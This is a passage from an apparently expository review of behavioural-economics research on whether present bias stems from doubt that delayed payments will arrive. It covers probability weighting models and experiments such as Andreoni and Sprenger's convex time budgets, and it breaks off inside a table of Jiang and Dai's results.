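In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2024) criticises this evidence because hypothetical choices give people no reason to answer carefully, and because few people spend a small cash payment the same day. Reddinger used work instead of money, asking participants to divide 360 short tasks between one Wednesday and the next. Each task was to count the zeros in a string of sixteen digits. Participants chose on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday, just before the work started. The exchange rate between the two days varied, so putting off a task could mean doing more or fewer tasks later.

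In the baseline version, each of a participant's ten choices had a 10 per cent chance of counting. In another version, some participants knew on the Wednesday that the choice they were making would count. Reddinger estimated the factor by which people marked down all future effort relative to effort today. It was 1.009 in the baseline, which means no present bias, and 0.581 when the choice was certain to count.

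This is stronger evidence than the hypothetical choices, but it concerns unpleasant work, which people are tempted to put off. Reddinger also did not measure whether participants doubted that they would have to do the later work. A simpler explanation may be that people stick to a sensible plan when it will probably not matter, and give in to temptation only when the work is real.

### A model with distorted probabilities

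In 2008 Halevy turned the idea into a model. As in Yaari's problem, something may stop a future benefit from arriving, and the hazard rate is constant. But the chooser does not weight the benefit by its survival probability. She weights it by a function *g* of that probability, where *g*(0) = 0 and *g*(1) = 1. If *s* is the chance of surviving one period and *δ* (delta) is the discount factor for pure time preference over one period, her overall discount factor after *t* periods is

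*D*(*t*) = *δ*^*t* × *g*(*s*^*t*).

If *g*(*p*) equals *p*, the model reduces to expected utility. The certainty effect requires *g* to fall steeply as *p* drops just below 1. Halevy took his function from a theory of choice under risk that Yaari published in 1987.

Halevy's example has a hazard rate of 1 per cent a week and no pure time preference. The chooser faces two pairs of options, $100 now or $110 in four weeks, and $100 in 26 weeks or $110 in 30. To put numbers on the distortion, suppose she uses a function from a family that the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 1998:

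*g*(*p*) = exp(−(−ln *p*)^0.5).

If she values every dollar equally, the options are worth:

| Option | Survival probability | Expected value | Value using *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 now | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| $110 in 4 weeks | 0.961 | $105.67 | $90.02 |
| $100 in 26 weeks | 0.770 | $77.00 | $59.98 |
| $110 in 30 weeks | 0.740 | $81.37 | $63.52 |

She should wait in both pairs if she goes by expected value. Using *g*, she takes the $100 now but still prefers $110 in 30 weeks to $100 in 26. The first 4 per cent of risk lowers the payment's value to her by 18 per cent because it turns a sure payment into a gamble. In the later pair, both options are already gambles, so another 3 percentage points of risk hardly matter.

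The same function reproduces Keren and Roelofsma's result. If both payments in the first pair have only a 50 per cent chance to begin with, the $100 now is worth $43.49 to her and the $110 in four weeks is worth $46.72, so she waits. Even a 90 per cent chance is enough to make her wait.

A gradual fall like theirs could arise if people had different degrees of doubt about the later payment. Suppose everybody used this *g* and had no pure time preference. Then someone who put the chance of default within four weeks between 0.9 and 6.9 per cent would take the sure 100 florins, but would wait if both options had a 90 per cent chance of payment. Someone who put it between 6.9 and 15.4 per cent would wait only when the stated chance of payment fell to 50 per cent. The 39 per cent who still took the smaller sum at 50 per cent would have to put the chance of default even higher, but many of them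 were more likely just impatient.

Halevy's model also produces a change of mind, which a falling hazard rate cannot. If the chooser has picked the $110 in 30 weeks and the promise is still good after 26, she compares $100 immediately with $110 in four weeks. The risk she has already survived no longer counts, so the $100 is certain and she switches to it. She could avoid the switch by continuing to count that risk. The economist Mark Machina has proposed that people who depart from expected utility should do this to remain consistent.

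### How much doubt the $100 now requires

With the certainty effect, a much smaller chance of default is enough to explain why someone refuses to wait. The table compares the break-even default probabilities given earlier with those for someone who values every dollar equally but weights probabilities with Prelec's function. As before, the figures for the yearly offers assume that money taken now could earn 4 per cent in savings.

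| Later option | Undistorted probabilities | Square-root utility of the payment alone | Probabilities distorted by *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 in a year | 5.5% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| $110 in four weeks | 9.1% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| $150 in a year | 30.7% | 16.7% | 12.6% |

A person with this *g* would refuse $110 in a year from a payer with a 1 in 300 chance of default. Almost any private individual is at least that likely to default, and the average credit-card debtor is more than ten times as likely. Refusing $150 still requires serious distrust of the payer, but no longer an absurd amount.

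These figures depend heavily on the shape of *g* very close to certainty, where Prelec's function falls very steeply. Someone whose choices followed it would pay about $3 to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of losing $100, although the average loss is only 10 cents. Researchers usually estimate such functions from lotteries with much larger risks. In the Zurich experiment described below, for example, the probabilities ran from 5 to 95 per cent. The estimates for a 99.7 per cent chance are therefore extrapolations, and the 0.3 per cent in the table is reliable only if the formula holds that close to certainty.

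### The mathematical link between risk and time

The certainty effect and present bias turn out to be nearly the same condition on *g*. Suppose someone is indifferent between a sure sum *x* and a chance *p* of a larger sum *y*, so that *u*(*x*) = *g*(*p*)*u*(*y*), taking the utility of nothing as zero. If the experimenter multiplies both probabilities by *q*, she switches to the larger sum when

*g*(*pq*) > *g*(*p*) × *g*(*q*).

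Present bias over a single period means that she is less patient between now and the next period than between any two later neighbouring periods. In symbols, *D*(0)/*D*(1) must be greater than *D*(*t*)/*D*(*t* + 1). The pure discount factor *δ* cancels, which leaves

*g*(*s*^(*t*+1)) > *g*(*s*) × *g*(*s*^*t*).

This is the first condition with *s* in place of *p* and *s*^*t* in place of *q*.

Under Halevy's 2008 theorem, a person is present-biased in this sense if and only if the elasticity of *g* increases with probability. The elasticity is the percentage by which the weight falls when the probability falls by 1 per cent. For Prelec's function it is about 2.5 at a probability of 96 per cent, 1.0 at 77 per cent and 0.6 at 50 per cent. A given percentage loss of probability therefore reduces the weight by the largest percentage near certainty.

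In 2011 Saito, in *Strotz Meets Allais*, showed that only half of the theorem is true. An increasing elasticity does lead to present bias, but present bias does not require it. Saito's counterexample is

*g*(*p*) = √*p* / (√*p* + √(1 − *p*))²,

which satisfies *g*(*pq*) > *g*(*p*) × *g*(*q*) everywhere, although its elasticity falls as *p* rises from zero. The error came from a lemma that the economist Uzi Segal had published in 1987 and on which Halevy had relied.

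An increasing elasticity corresponds to a stronger pattern called the common ratio effect. A person who shows it moves towards the larger, less likely prize whenever both probabilities shrink in proportion, even if neither prize was certain at the start. The certainty effect is the special case in which one prize was certain at the start. Saito proposed a simpler pair of equivalences, in which the certainty effect matches present bias and the common ratio effect matches impatience that keeps falling at every later date, as in hyperbolic discounting.

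Chakraborty and colleagues, who include both Halevy and Saito, found that this correction was also wrong, because the step from time back to risk fails when periods are whole numbers. Present bias over a single period restricts *g* only for pairs of probabilities in which one is a whole-number power of the other, such as 0.9 and 0.81, so it has no direct implication for a pair like 0.9 and 0.5. In their online appendix (2019), they construct an example of a person who is always least patient about a one-period wait when it starts now, but who is less patient about a two-period wait that starts after three periods than about one that starts now. She is present-biased by the usual definition but does not always show the certainty effect.

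To repair the result, they require that a wait of any length be hardest to bear when it starts now. The certainty effect then follows, except that for some probabilities the person may be indifferent instead of switching her preference. For single payments that can fall due at any moment, a person shows the strict certainty effect if and only if she is indifferent between a payment due now and a larger later one, but prefers the larger one whenever both are still in the future. If she satisfies the independence axiom, the passage of time never changes her preference.

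The result for single payments holds for any smoothly falling survival probability, not just one with a constant hazard rate. It also holds with pure time preference, as long as delaying two gambles by the same amount does not reverse her choice between them. But the theorems assume that she sees delay as a risk and treats that risk like the odds in a lottery. They show that the default account can explain present bias when people distort probabilities, but experiments are needed to test whether it does.

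### Whether the same people show both effects

If distorted probabilities cause present bias, the people who distort probabilities most in lotteries should have discount rates that fall fastest as the wait gets longer. *Viewing the future through a warped lens* (Epper, Fehr-Duda and Bruhin, 2011) tested this on 112 students in Zurich. The researchers estimated each student's probability weights from the values he or she gave to 20 lotteries. The students also chose between 60 Swiss francs the next day and larger sums two or four months later. One lottery choice and one choice over time determined each student's actual payment.

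The researchers tried to make the later payments credible and as convenient as the earlier ones. Students received official vouchers from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, and everyone had to go to the same cash desk, whichever date they had chosen.

Among the 89 students whose choices gave exact discount rates, the average yearly rate was 36.8 per cent for the two-month wait and 29.9 per cent for the four-month wait. The rate fell for 54 per cent of these students, stayed constant for 29 per cent and rose for 17 per cent. Prelec's exponent, which is 1 for someone who does not distort probabilities and lower for stronger distortion, averaged 0.43 among students whose rate fell, 0.57 among those whose rate stayed constant and 0.63 among those whose rate rose. The curvature of the students' utility functions did not predict the fall in their rates, and neither did their sex, age, income,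 investment experience or score on a short reasoning test.

Epper and colleagues accept that an unmeasured mental trait might explain this correlation by making people insensitive to differences in both probability and delay. The experiment also did not measure the students' doubts about payment, so it tested only one of the two parts of the explanation.

But the explanation needs only a little doubt. The researchers calculated that the students' average choices would fit a 1 per cent yearly chance of non-payment and a pure time preference of about 8.5 per cent a year. For a payer as safe as a Swiss federal university, a 1 per cent chance of default is much easier to believe than the 19 per cent or more that would be needed to explain the same discount rates if people did not distort probabilities.

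### One explanation for seven findings

In *Risk in Time*, Epper and Fehr-Duda extend the same two assumptions to a whole group of puzzles. They assume that every future payment has some chance of failing, and that people weight probabilities in a way that produces the common ratio effect. They then show that the following findings should all occur:

- People take more risk with gambles that pay later.
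- Their discount rates fall as the wait grows.
- They value a gamble less if its risk resolves in stages.
- They discount more if they consider a long wait in parts.
- Many prefer to learn the result of a delayed gamble late.
- They discount risky payments less than sure ones.
- They value a delayed gamble less if they allow for the risk first and the delay second.

Suppose a gamble has an equal chance of paying $100 or $50. If it pays out today, the $50 is guaranteed. If it pays out in a year and there is a 10 per cent chance that nothing will arrive, even the $50 is uncertain, so the extra risk of aiming for $100 matters less. Using Prelec's function, the weight on the $100 rises from *g*(0.5), or 0.43, to *g*(0.45)/*g*(0.9), or 0.57.

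Dividing a wait into parts has a similar effect. A 90 per cent chance that a promise survives the year has a weight of 0.72. If the person instead thinks of two half-years, each with a survival probability of about 95 per cent, and multiplies the weights, she gets 0.63, because the sharp drop from certainty is counted twice. A promise of $100 is therefore worth $72 to her if she thinks of the year as a whole and $63 if she thinks of it in halves. This is one more reason why experimenters get different discount rates from different questions.

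To check the sizes of these effects, Epper and Fehr-Duda fixed one set of values for utility, probability weights and pure time preference, then estimated the yearly survival probability that best fitted each of several published data sets. The estimates ranged from 82.5 to 94.7 per cent. In a separate experiment designed to measure this probability, Islam, Diecidue and Hardardottir found an average of 93.4 per cent.

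Epper and Fehr-Duda consider these values plausible, but the values imply that 5 to 17 per cent of promised payments fail each year. Only about 3 per cent of S&P's B-graded companies default each year, and the payers here were mostly researchers at Western universities. At least one of the estimates, the 94.7 per cent from the Zurich students, is also too pessimistic. It makes the model value a payment two months away at 89.3 per cent of its full amount, when the observed figure was 92.7. This happens because Epper and Fehr-Duda matched the students' average discount rate over each wait to the model's rate at the end of the wait, which is lower than the model's average.

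They also asked 282 German-speaking Swiss what had influenced their choices. About 24 per cent mentioned some doubt about getting the money, for example that it might not be delivered or that the organisers were not trustworthy. These people discounted delayed payments more steeply than the others, but did not differ in their choices between lotteries. Their estimated yearly survival probability averaged 77.0 per cent.

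For the other 76 per cent, who said no such doubt had affected them, the estimated survival probability was still only 87.3 per cent. Either these people had doubts they were unaware of, or the estimate also picks up impatience that has nothing to do with default. The second seems more likely, because the model assumes everyone has the same pure time preference of 10 per cent a year, so any impatience beyond that must show up as extra risk.

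The model also fits worst where present bias is strongest. For a sure $110 in four weeks, it predicts a value of $81.86 in Weber and Chapman's experiment, but the participants valued it at $70.52. It does not explain why people wait more readily for large sums either. Epper and colleagues point out that people become more risk averse as the stakes rise, which should make them discount large payments more.

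Without expected utility, a theory must also specify how people combine a lottery's odds with the risk that a delayed payment never arrives. Andreoni, Feldman and Sprenger (2017), in *A Stream of Prospects or a Prospect of Streams*, stress that whether people evaluate risk or time first makes no difference under expected utility, but otherwise matters. Epper and Fehr-Duda's model explains most of the seven findings only if people merge the two risks into one probability before applying *g*. If people weighted the risks separately, doubt about payment would make everyone look more impatient, but would not make them more patient when both payments are risky. Andreoni and Sprenger's experiments with stated chances of payment produced choices that neither version of the model predicts.

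Epper and Fehr-Duda say the decisive test would be to change how likely people think it is that something will go wrong, and see whether their choices change as the model predicts. Mahrer's experiment with children came close, but any version of the default account predicts its result. To support their version, an experimenter would have to show that greater trust narrows the gap between people's patience when one payment is immediate and their patience when both are in the future, and that it does so most for those who distort probabilities most.

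## Experiments that control the risk of payment

If people take $100 today because they doubt that the $110 will come, more of them should wait when an experimenter reduces that doubt. Experimenters can't remove it entirely, because any future payment is a promise. But they can make both payments as safe as possible and then add a risk whose size everyone knows.

### Making both payments equally safe

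The most common precaution is to delay the sooner payment as well, which economists call a front-end delay. Suppose someone thinks that 5 per cent of researchers never pay. A promise of $104 in four weeks is worth $98.80 to her on average, so she prefers $100 now. If the $100 is instead paid in a week, it is worth only $95 to her, and she waits for the $104. This delay doesn't remove doubts that grow with the wait, so careful experimenters also try to earn their subjects' trust.

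In their 2012 study, Andreoni and Sprenger took unusual trouble to assure their subjects that they would be paid. The subjects were 80 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, who all lived on campus and had locked mailboxes. Andreoni made every payment by personal cheque, sent through the campus mail. Each student got at least $5 on each of two dates, so nobody could save a trip to the bank by taking all the money at once. The students addressed the envelopes themselves and wrote the sums and dates inside the flaps. Andreoni also gave them his business card and offered to deliver any missing payment by hand immediately. All 80 said that they expected to get their money.

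Cheung (2013), in *On the Elicitation of Time Preference under Conditions of Risk*, repeated part of the experiment with 63 students in Australia and sent the cheques by guaranteed express post. The students could see that he was willing to spend about A$5 to post a cheque that might be worth only A$5. All 63 said they trusted him to pay exactly as promised.

### Dividing tokens between two dates

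Andreoni and Sprenger had students divide 100 tokens between a payment one week away and another 28 or 56 days after that, rather than pick one of two sums. This method is called a convex time budget. A token was always worth 20 cents on the later date but between 14 and 20 cents on the sooner one, so each token was worth between 0 and 43 per cent more if the student waited.

Seven exchange rates and two delays made 14 decisions. The students made all 14 under each of six pairs of payment probabilities:

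- 100 per cent for both payments, and 50 per cent for both
- 100 per cent for the sooner and 80 for the later, and 50 and 40 per cent
- 80 per cent for the sooner and 100 for the later, and 40 and 50 per cent

A random draw then picked one of each student's 84 decisions to count. One roll of a ten-sided die for each date immediately determined whether that date's payment would be sent, so feelings about waiting for the result could not affect the choices.

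Under expected utility, a student should divide the tokens so that

*u*′(*x*₁) / [*D* × *u*′(*x*₂)] = (1 + *r*) × *q*₂/*q*₁.

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the sooner and later payments, *u*′ is the extra utility of one more dollar, *D* is the discount factor between the two dates, *r* is the interest for waiting, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the chances of payment. The chances appear only as a ratio, so she should divide her tokens the same way under both pairs of chances in each line of the list.

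A participant's private doubts about the later payment do not change this prediction. If she thinks that 3 per cent of later cheques go astray, she puts the chances of receiving the two payments at 100 and 97 per cent when the experimenter calls both certain. When he gives each a 50 per cent chance, she puts them at 50 and 48.5 per cent, which is the same ratio.

### What the students did

When the chance of receiving each payment fell from 100 to 50 per cent, only 12 of the 80 students divided their tokens the same way in all 14 decisions. The other 85 per cent violated the prediction of identical choices in an average of 11.4 decisions. Moving a single token counts as a violation, but most of the changes were much larger.

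| Chances compared (sooner/later) | Average violations, out of 14 | Students with none | Average change in the sooner date's share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/100 and 50/50 | 9.7 | 15% | 27 points, in either direction |
| 100/80 and 50/40 | 10.9 | 7.5% | 15 points higher when the sooner payment was certain |
| 80/100 and 40/50 | 9.7 | 17.5% | 16 points lower when the later payment was certain |

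Students put all their tokens on one date in 81 per cent of decisions when both payments were certain, but in only 26 per cent when each payment had a 50 per cent chance. When waiting earned no interest, they put far more tokens on the sooner date if payment was certain than if it was risky. As the interest rose, they quickly moved tokens to the later date when payment was certain, and soon had fewer on the sooner date than under risk.

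In the other two comparisons, the students favoured whichever payment was certain. Those who departed furthest from the prediction when both payments were equally likely also tended to favour certain payments most.

The theory worked well when neither payment was certain. Andreoni and Sprenger estimated a utility function from choices in which both payments had a 50 per cent chance, and used it to predict choices in which the chances were 50/40 and 40/50 per cent. The predictions accounted for 88 and 58 per cent of the variation, respectively.

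Andreoni and Sprenger concluded that present bias may come from a preference for certainty, since money in hand is usually the only certain payment on offer. A preference for immediate payment cannot explain their results, because every payment was at least a week away and the students also favoured the later payment when it was the certain one.

### A separate utility for certain payments

The weighting function *g* from the previous section also implies a preference for certain payments, so it could explain the last two rows of the table. Andreoni and Sprenger reject this explanation because of the first row. If a student weights each payment by *g* of its probability, the later payment's weight relative to the sooner one's is *g*(1)/*g*(1) when both are certain and *g*(0.5)/*g*(0.5) when both are risky. Both ratios equal 1, so she should make the same choices in both cases.

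A version of *g* that also depends on the date, which they attribute to Halevy, allows the two ratios to differ. But the difference would act like a change in the interest rate, pushing tokens towards the same date at every exchange rate. The students instead put more on the sooner date under certainty than under risk when interest was zero, and less when it was high.

They propose instead that people have two utility functions, *v* for certain outcomes and *u* for uncertain ones, with *v* higher. The model is in Andreoni and Sprenger (2009), *Certain and Uncertain Utility*, where

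*v*(*x*) = *x*^*α* and *u*(*x*) = *x*^(*α*−*β*).

They compare their model to the standard model of present bias, which discounts everything in the future by one extra factor. Their model applies that extra discount to everything uncertain instead.

In a survey about very large prizes, 134 students in three groups chose between 10 million and a slightly less likely 50 million. When the 10 million was certain and the 50 million had a 99 per cent chance, 42 per cent chose the 10 million. Only 23 per cent of the second group did so when the chances were 99 and 98 per cent. In the third group, with chances of 98 and 97 per cent, 31 per cent did, which was not significantly different from 23. Preferences seemed to change only when the 10 million stopped being certain, but with only 40 to 52 students in each group, the survey could have missed a smaller shift between the second and third groups.

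Under the model, even a tiny risk of default could explain why people choose the smaller payment. Suppose *α* is 0.9 and *β* is 0.05, and the chooser considers each payment by itself. A sure $100 is worth 63.1 to her. A sure $110 would be worth 68.7, but a one-in-a-million chance of default reduces that to 54.3, so she takes the $100, as she would with any chance of default, however small.

With the same numbers, the model wrongly predicts that she would rather have a sure $100 than a coin flip that pays either $110 or $120, because it values the coin flip at 56.4. Economists call choosing an option that always pays less a violation of stochastic dominance. Andreoni and Sprenger acknowledge the problem and suggest that people might discard such options before they compare the rest.

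### Why separate risks reward spreading

The separate die rolls for each payment in the 2012 study gave students a reason to spread their tokens between the two dates that had nothing to do with certainty. Take a student with $20 to divide, no interest for waiting, and a 50 per cent chance of receiving each payment. She can expect $10 on average however she divides the money, but spreading it is safer. If she puts it all on one date, she has a 50 per cent chance of getting nothing, but if she puts $10 on each, that chance falls to 25 per cent because both rolls would have to fail.

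Standard theory gives her no credit for this, because it adds up the utility of each date separately and so never considers the total. Suppose that she does care about the total, and that her utility is its square root. Putting all $20 on one date gives her

½√20 ≈ 2.24,

and an even split gives her

¼√20 + ½√10 ≈ 2.70.

Even if waiting earns 43 per cent, a participant does best to leave about 30 of her 100 tokens on the sooner date, whereas she would leave none there if both payments were certain.

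Three comments on the study, all published in the *American Economic Review* in 2015, address this point. In one of Cheung's two tests, 81 students chose between a sooner and a later sum, as in the standard choice, and could not divide the money between the two dates. The sooner sum was always a week away. In half of the questions both sums were certain, and in the other half each had a 50 per cent chance of being paid. The students chose almost identically in the two cases. After a correction for the curvature of utility, their estimated discount rates were 39.1 per cent a year with certain payments and 38.8 per cent with risky ones.

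Keren and Roelofsma found a large effect when they halved the chances of payment in a similar choice, but their sooner payment was immediate. If people treat only money in hand as certain, halving the chances should matter much less when both payments are promised for later, as Cheung found. His result also fits plain expected utility.

In his other experiment, Cheung kept the tokens but added a condition in which one roll decided both payments, so students received both or neither. The payments were still risky, but dividing tokens between them no longer reduced the chance of getting nothing. If the direct preference for certainty were the whole explanation, students should have divided their tokens as they did under separate rolls.

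Miao and Zhong (2014), in *Comment on “Risk Preferences are Not Time Preferences”*, ran the same comparison with 111 subjects. They added a condition in which exactly one of the two payments would arrive, so a person who split her tokens was sure to get something. The table gives the average number of tokens subjects put on the sooner date, for choices where that date was one week away. The later date came five weeks after it in Cheung's experiment and four weeks after it in Miao and Zhong's.

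| Risk of payment | Cheung, no interest | Cheung, 43% interest | Miao and Zhong, no interest | Miao and Zhong, 43% interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both certain | 84.0 | 8.6 | 84.0 | 13.0 |
| 50% chance, both succeed or both fail | 74.3 | 15.6 | 70.6 | 13.0 |
| 50% chance each, separately | 60.8 | 29.8 | 55.5 | 40.2 |
| Exactly one arrives | – | – | 55.0 | 41.9 |

In Cheung's experiment, separate rolls changed the average decision by about 30 tokens compared with certainty, and a single roll changed it by about 15. Spreading tokens across the two payments therefore accounts for roughly half of the effect. Cheung does not settle what explains the other half, but mentions a referee's suggestion that some students did not realise that spreading was pointless when one roll decided both payments. A fair number of students did split their tokens evenly in that case.

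Miao and Zhong's results are clearer. For the dates in the table, their subjects treated payments that succeeded or failed together the same as certain ones at every exchange rate except zero interest. For payments 16 and 20 weeks away, there were more differences, but at the higher rates they were only three or four tokens. These results are hard to reconcile with a direct preference for certainty, because a payment that depends on a roll is uncertain whether or not another payment depends on the same roll.

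### Two ways to explain the spreading

Miao and Zhong conclude that people's attitude to risk is separate from their willingness to move money between dates. They fitted a model in which a person combines the two payments into a single total and then accounts for the risk to that total. The average subject hardly cared how the money was split between the dates. Her estimated exponent for time was 0.988, where 1 would mean she did not care at all. Her exponent for risk was 0.441, so her attitude to gambles was close to that of the square-root chooser above.

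Epper and Fehr-Duda, in *Balancing on a Budget Line*, show that distorted probabilities can also explain the spreading, provided people apply the distortion to the total and not to each payment separately. Miao and Zhong also estimated a model of this kind, and their estimates illustrate this. The weight of a 50 per cent chance is 0.420, while the weights of a 25 and a 75 per cent chance add up to 0.999.

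A student who puts $20 on one date values it at 20 × 0.420, or $8.40. If she puts $10 on each of two dates, she has a 75 per cent chance of getting at least $10 and a 25 per cent chance of getting all $20. Her weights on those two chances add up to 0.999, so she values the split at $9.99. If one roll decides both payments, she values any split at $8.40. Andreoni and Sprenger's argument against probability weighting therefore holds only for people who weight each payment separately.

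Caring about the total could also explain why students favoured certain payments. Suppose that waiting earns 25 per cent and that the chooser has square-root utility of the total and no impatience. She would divide her tokens like this:

| Chances (sooner/later) | Tokens on the sooner date |
|---|---|
| 100/80 | 100 |
| 50/40 | 58 |
| 80/100 | 0 |
| 40/50 | 22 |

Like the students, she leans towards whichever payment is certain, although she has no special liking for certainty. She wants to avoid ending up with nothing, and a certain payment guarantees her something without her having to spread her money across payments.

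Schmidt's *Risk Preferences may be Time Preferences* argues that the results fit discounted expected utility, because Andreoni and Sprenger confuse income with consumption. Somebody with savings can spend a cheque whenever she likes, so she has reason to care about the total she receives. But a $20 risk is too small to matter if she considers her whole wealth, for the reasons Rabin gave. With $50,000 in the bank, she would take all the money at the later date once waiting earned a few per cent. The students' choice to split the money between dates fits expected utility only if they considered that money separately from the rest of their wealth.

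In a reply in the same issue, Andreoni and Sprenger maintain that the risk of non-payment can be mistaken for present bias, and that measurements of risk aversion do not show how much people want to smooth payments over time. They think the three comments reinforce both points. Miao and Zhong's estimates support the point about smoothing, but the three comments leave little need for a separate utility function for certain outcomes, the original paper's most distinctive proposal.

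### How much impatience remains when payment is safe

The students were impatient despite the safeguards, and all 80 of them expected to be paid. Andreoni and Sprenger estimated a discount rate of about 30 per cent a year, which was nearly the same whether payments were certain or had a 50 per cent chance of being made. Anyone who applied that rate over a full year would choose $100 today over any amount below $130 a year later.

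A student who thought there was a 2 per cent chance of a problem with the cheque would probably still have said she expected to be paid. If she valued every dollar equally, a 2 per cent chance of default every four weeks would produce the whole 30 per cent annual discount rate. But that adds up to a 23 per cent chance of default within a year, which is implausibly high for a cheque from a professor at her own university who had promised to replace it, so some of the 30 per cent must have another source.

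In a companion study, also from 2012, Andreoni and Sprenger used the token method with the same kinds of safeguards and no added risk, and found no present bias. Their estimates were close to those for certain payments in the main study. Miao and Zhong compared a four-week wait that began in one week with one that began in 16 weeks. Subjects discounted the nearer wait by an extra factor of only 0.996, which was not significantly different from 1. According to Reddinger, a review by Imai, Rutter and Camerer of 28 studies that used the token method also found no present bias for money.

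These findings fit the default-risk explanation, since people who trust both payments equally have no reason to treat the present as special. But a front-end delay removes the option of immediate payment, which is where present bias usually appears, so Miao and Zhong's comparison cannot show whether their subjects would have chosen cash paid the same day.

### When the choice is certain to count

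All of these experiments share another source of uncertainty. Each of Andreoni and Sprenger's students made 84 decisions, only one of which would count, so even a "certain" payment had little chance of being paid. Andreoni and Sprenger told the students to treat each decision as if it would count. Earlier research suggested that people do this, but Reddinger cites later studies in which many people did not.

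Reddinger's experiment with counting tasks on two Wednesdays tests whether this matters. Online workers made choices on Monday and again on the first Wednesday. Before the second round, one group knew whether Monday's or Wednesday's choices would count, another knew which of the five exchange rates would count, a third knew both and a fourth knew neither.

The 2025 version of the paper gives these estimates of the present-bias factor, which multiplies the weight people give to all future effort. A lower factor means stronger present bias.

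| What workers knew on the Wednesday | Chance that a choice would count | Present-bias factor | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the day nor the rate | 10% | 0.895 | 0.058 |
| The day | 20% | 0.775 | 0.128 |
| The rate | 50% | 0.336 | 0.213 |
| Both | 100% | 0.281 | 0.190 |

Workers whose choice was certain to count treated effort today as 3.6 times as unpleasant as the same effort a week later. When the day came, many more of them assigned less than a tenth of the tasks to it than had planned to on the Monday. Workers whose choice had a 10 per cent chance of counting showed only slight present bias.

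The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The previous section's figures, 0.581 and 1.009, came from the same experiment, as reported in the 2024 version of the paper. Both versions show a large gap, but the estimates vary greatly with the method used. Workers who knew the rate each made only two usable choices, compared with ten for the others. To estimate present bias for the workers who knew the rate, Reddinger assumed that they had the same daily discounting and dislike of long work sessions as the group that knew neither the day nor the rate.

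The pattern across the four groups also does not quite fit a certainty effect. Reducing the chance from 100 to 50 per cent barely changed the factor, and most of the change came between 50 and 20 per cent. A certainty effect should have produced the largest change as soon as the choice was no longer certain to count, as happened when Keren and Roelofsma reduced their chances from 100 to 90 per cent. Reddinger's groups were too small to settle the question.

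A hidden risk of default can explain very little of the present bias here. A worker who postpones a task might never have to do it, if she drops out before the second Wednesday and gives up her $5 bonus. This makes postponed work seem lighter, just as doubt makes a postponed payment seem smaller. But only 8 of the 188 workers who finished the first Wednesday's tasks failed to finish the second's, and a 4 per cent chance of avoiding the work would lower the present-bias factor only from 1 to about 0.96.

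## What people believe about delayed payments

The default-risk explanation assumes that each person has their own estimate of the chance that a delayed payment won't be made, and researchers often infer that estimate from the choices it is supposed to explain. For example, *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies* (2023) infers from present bias that people attribute uncertainty to delayed rewards. That may be true, but other causes could produce the same choices. A better test is to ask people how sure they are of being paid, or to make them more or less sure, and see whether their choices vary with their confidence.

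### Asking people how sure they are

Patak and Reynolds (2007), in *Question-based assessments of delay discounting*, asked 24 adolescents to choose between immediate and delayed money, then to rate how certain they were of getting the delayed sums. The ratings fell as the wait grew. Those who felt less certain discounted more steeply, with a correlation of 0.55. In a group this small, the true correlation could be from about 0.2 to 0.8.

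In Tokyo, Takahashi and colleagues asked students to give the chance of payment as a percentage instead of a rating. The answers fitted a hyperbola better than an exponential curve, as Sozou's model predicts, and correlated with discounting at 0.47. The typical student put the chance of getting the money after a year at about 60 per cent.

The same students' choices suggest much less doubt. At their median discount rate, 1,000 yen in a year was worth over 800 yen today. But in choices between sure sums and lotteries with stated odds, the typical student valued a lottery at about its expected value, so a 60 per cent chance of 1,000 yen should have been worth only about 600 yen.

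The mismatch is larger for individuals. The paper lists estimates of doubt and discounting for 26 students, and 16 of them valued delayed money more highly than their own stated chances of payment would justify. The curve for one student implies a 39 per cent chance of payment after a week, but this student valued 1,000 yen in a week at nearly the full amount, so cannot have been using the stated figure when choosing. Another was about 98 per cent sure of payment after a year but, out of impatience, valued the 1,000 yen at only about 115.

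These mismatches also weaken the main evidence against the default account in that study, which is that students' aversion to doubt did not predict their discounting. If the stated chance of payment after *t* days is 1/(1 + *at*), the odds against payment are *at*. Takahashi and colleagues' formula then gives the delayed sum a value of

*A*/(1 + *kat*),

so a student's discount rate is *k* times *a*, and the aversion measure *k* is the discount rate divided by the stated doubt. For the two students above, *k* comes to about 0.001 and 360. In the lotteries the typical figure was about 1. Numbers this extreme probably reflect unreliable answers about doubt more than attitudes to risk, and they could easily hide a real correlation.

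The way the question is asked may create some of the doubt about payment. The money in Tokyo was hypothetical, so the students had to imagine a payer and then judge how reliable that payer was. Asking for a percentage also encourages answers below 100. Andreoni and Sprenger only asked whether their students expected to receive the cheques, and all of them said they did.

### Whether the doubt comes before the choice

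Doubt and discounting could go together for three reasons. Doubt may make people unwilling to wait. People may choose first and then report whatever level of doubt justifies the choice. Or something else may cause both, such as an unstable life that leaves someone distrustful of promises and in need of money quickly.

Jiang and Dai (2021), in *Time and risk perceptions mediate the causal impact of objective delay*, tested the second possibility. They pointed out that Patak and Reynolds had asked participants to imagine they had chosen the delayed money, which could encourage them to defend that choice. Their own experiment offered students at a Chinese university 40 yuan (about $6) after a wait of between one day and a year, or a smaller sum immediately. Each student received real money based on one of their choices, selected at random. One group chose first and then stated the chance of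 receiving the delayed money, while the other group stated the chance first.

If students adjusted their doubts to fit their choices, their doubts and choices should match more closely among those who chose before estimating the chance of payment. Jiang and Dai analysed data from 80 students and found no closer match in that group. The average estimate was also nearly the same in both groups. Thinking about the risk first did not make students less patient either. If anything, those who did so valued the delayed money slightly more, although the evidence for a difference was inconclusive.

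This makes justification an unlikely explanation for most of the correlation, at least in this kind of task. Students may still have tried to choose consistently with doubts they had just stated. Skylark and colleagues found that order can also matter when people guess a missing delay or reward.

### Making payment less certain

Random assignment can deal with the third possibility, because it spreads income, upbringing and temperament evenly between groups. In Jiang and Dai's second experiment, one group received the usual instructions. The other group learned that anyone who chose the later payment would have to remind the experimenter on the day it was due. The researchers dropped 15 of the 74 students for erratic answers and analysed the other 59.

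In a third experiment, every student had to send a reminder, but one group saw the date of each payment and the other saw the number of days until it. Earlier studies had found that people discount less when they see a date. The table shows the results of all three experiments, as rough averages over the year.

| Experiment and group | Stated chance of payment | Value of the later 40 yuan, as a share of 40 yuan |
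|---|---|---|
| 1: chose first | 47.3% | 40.2% |
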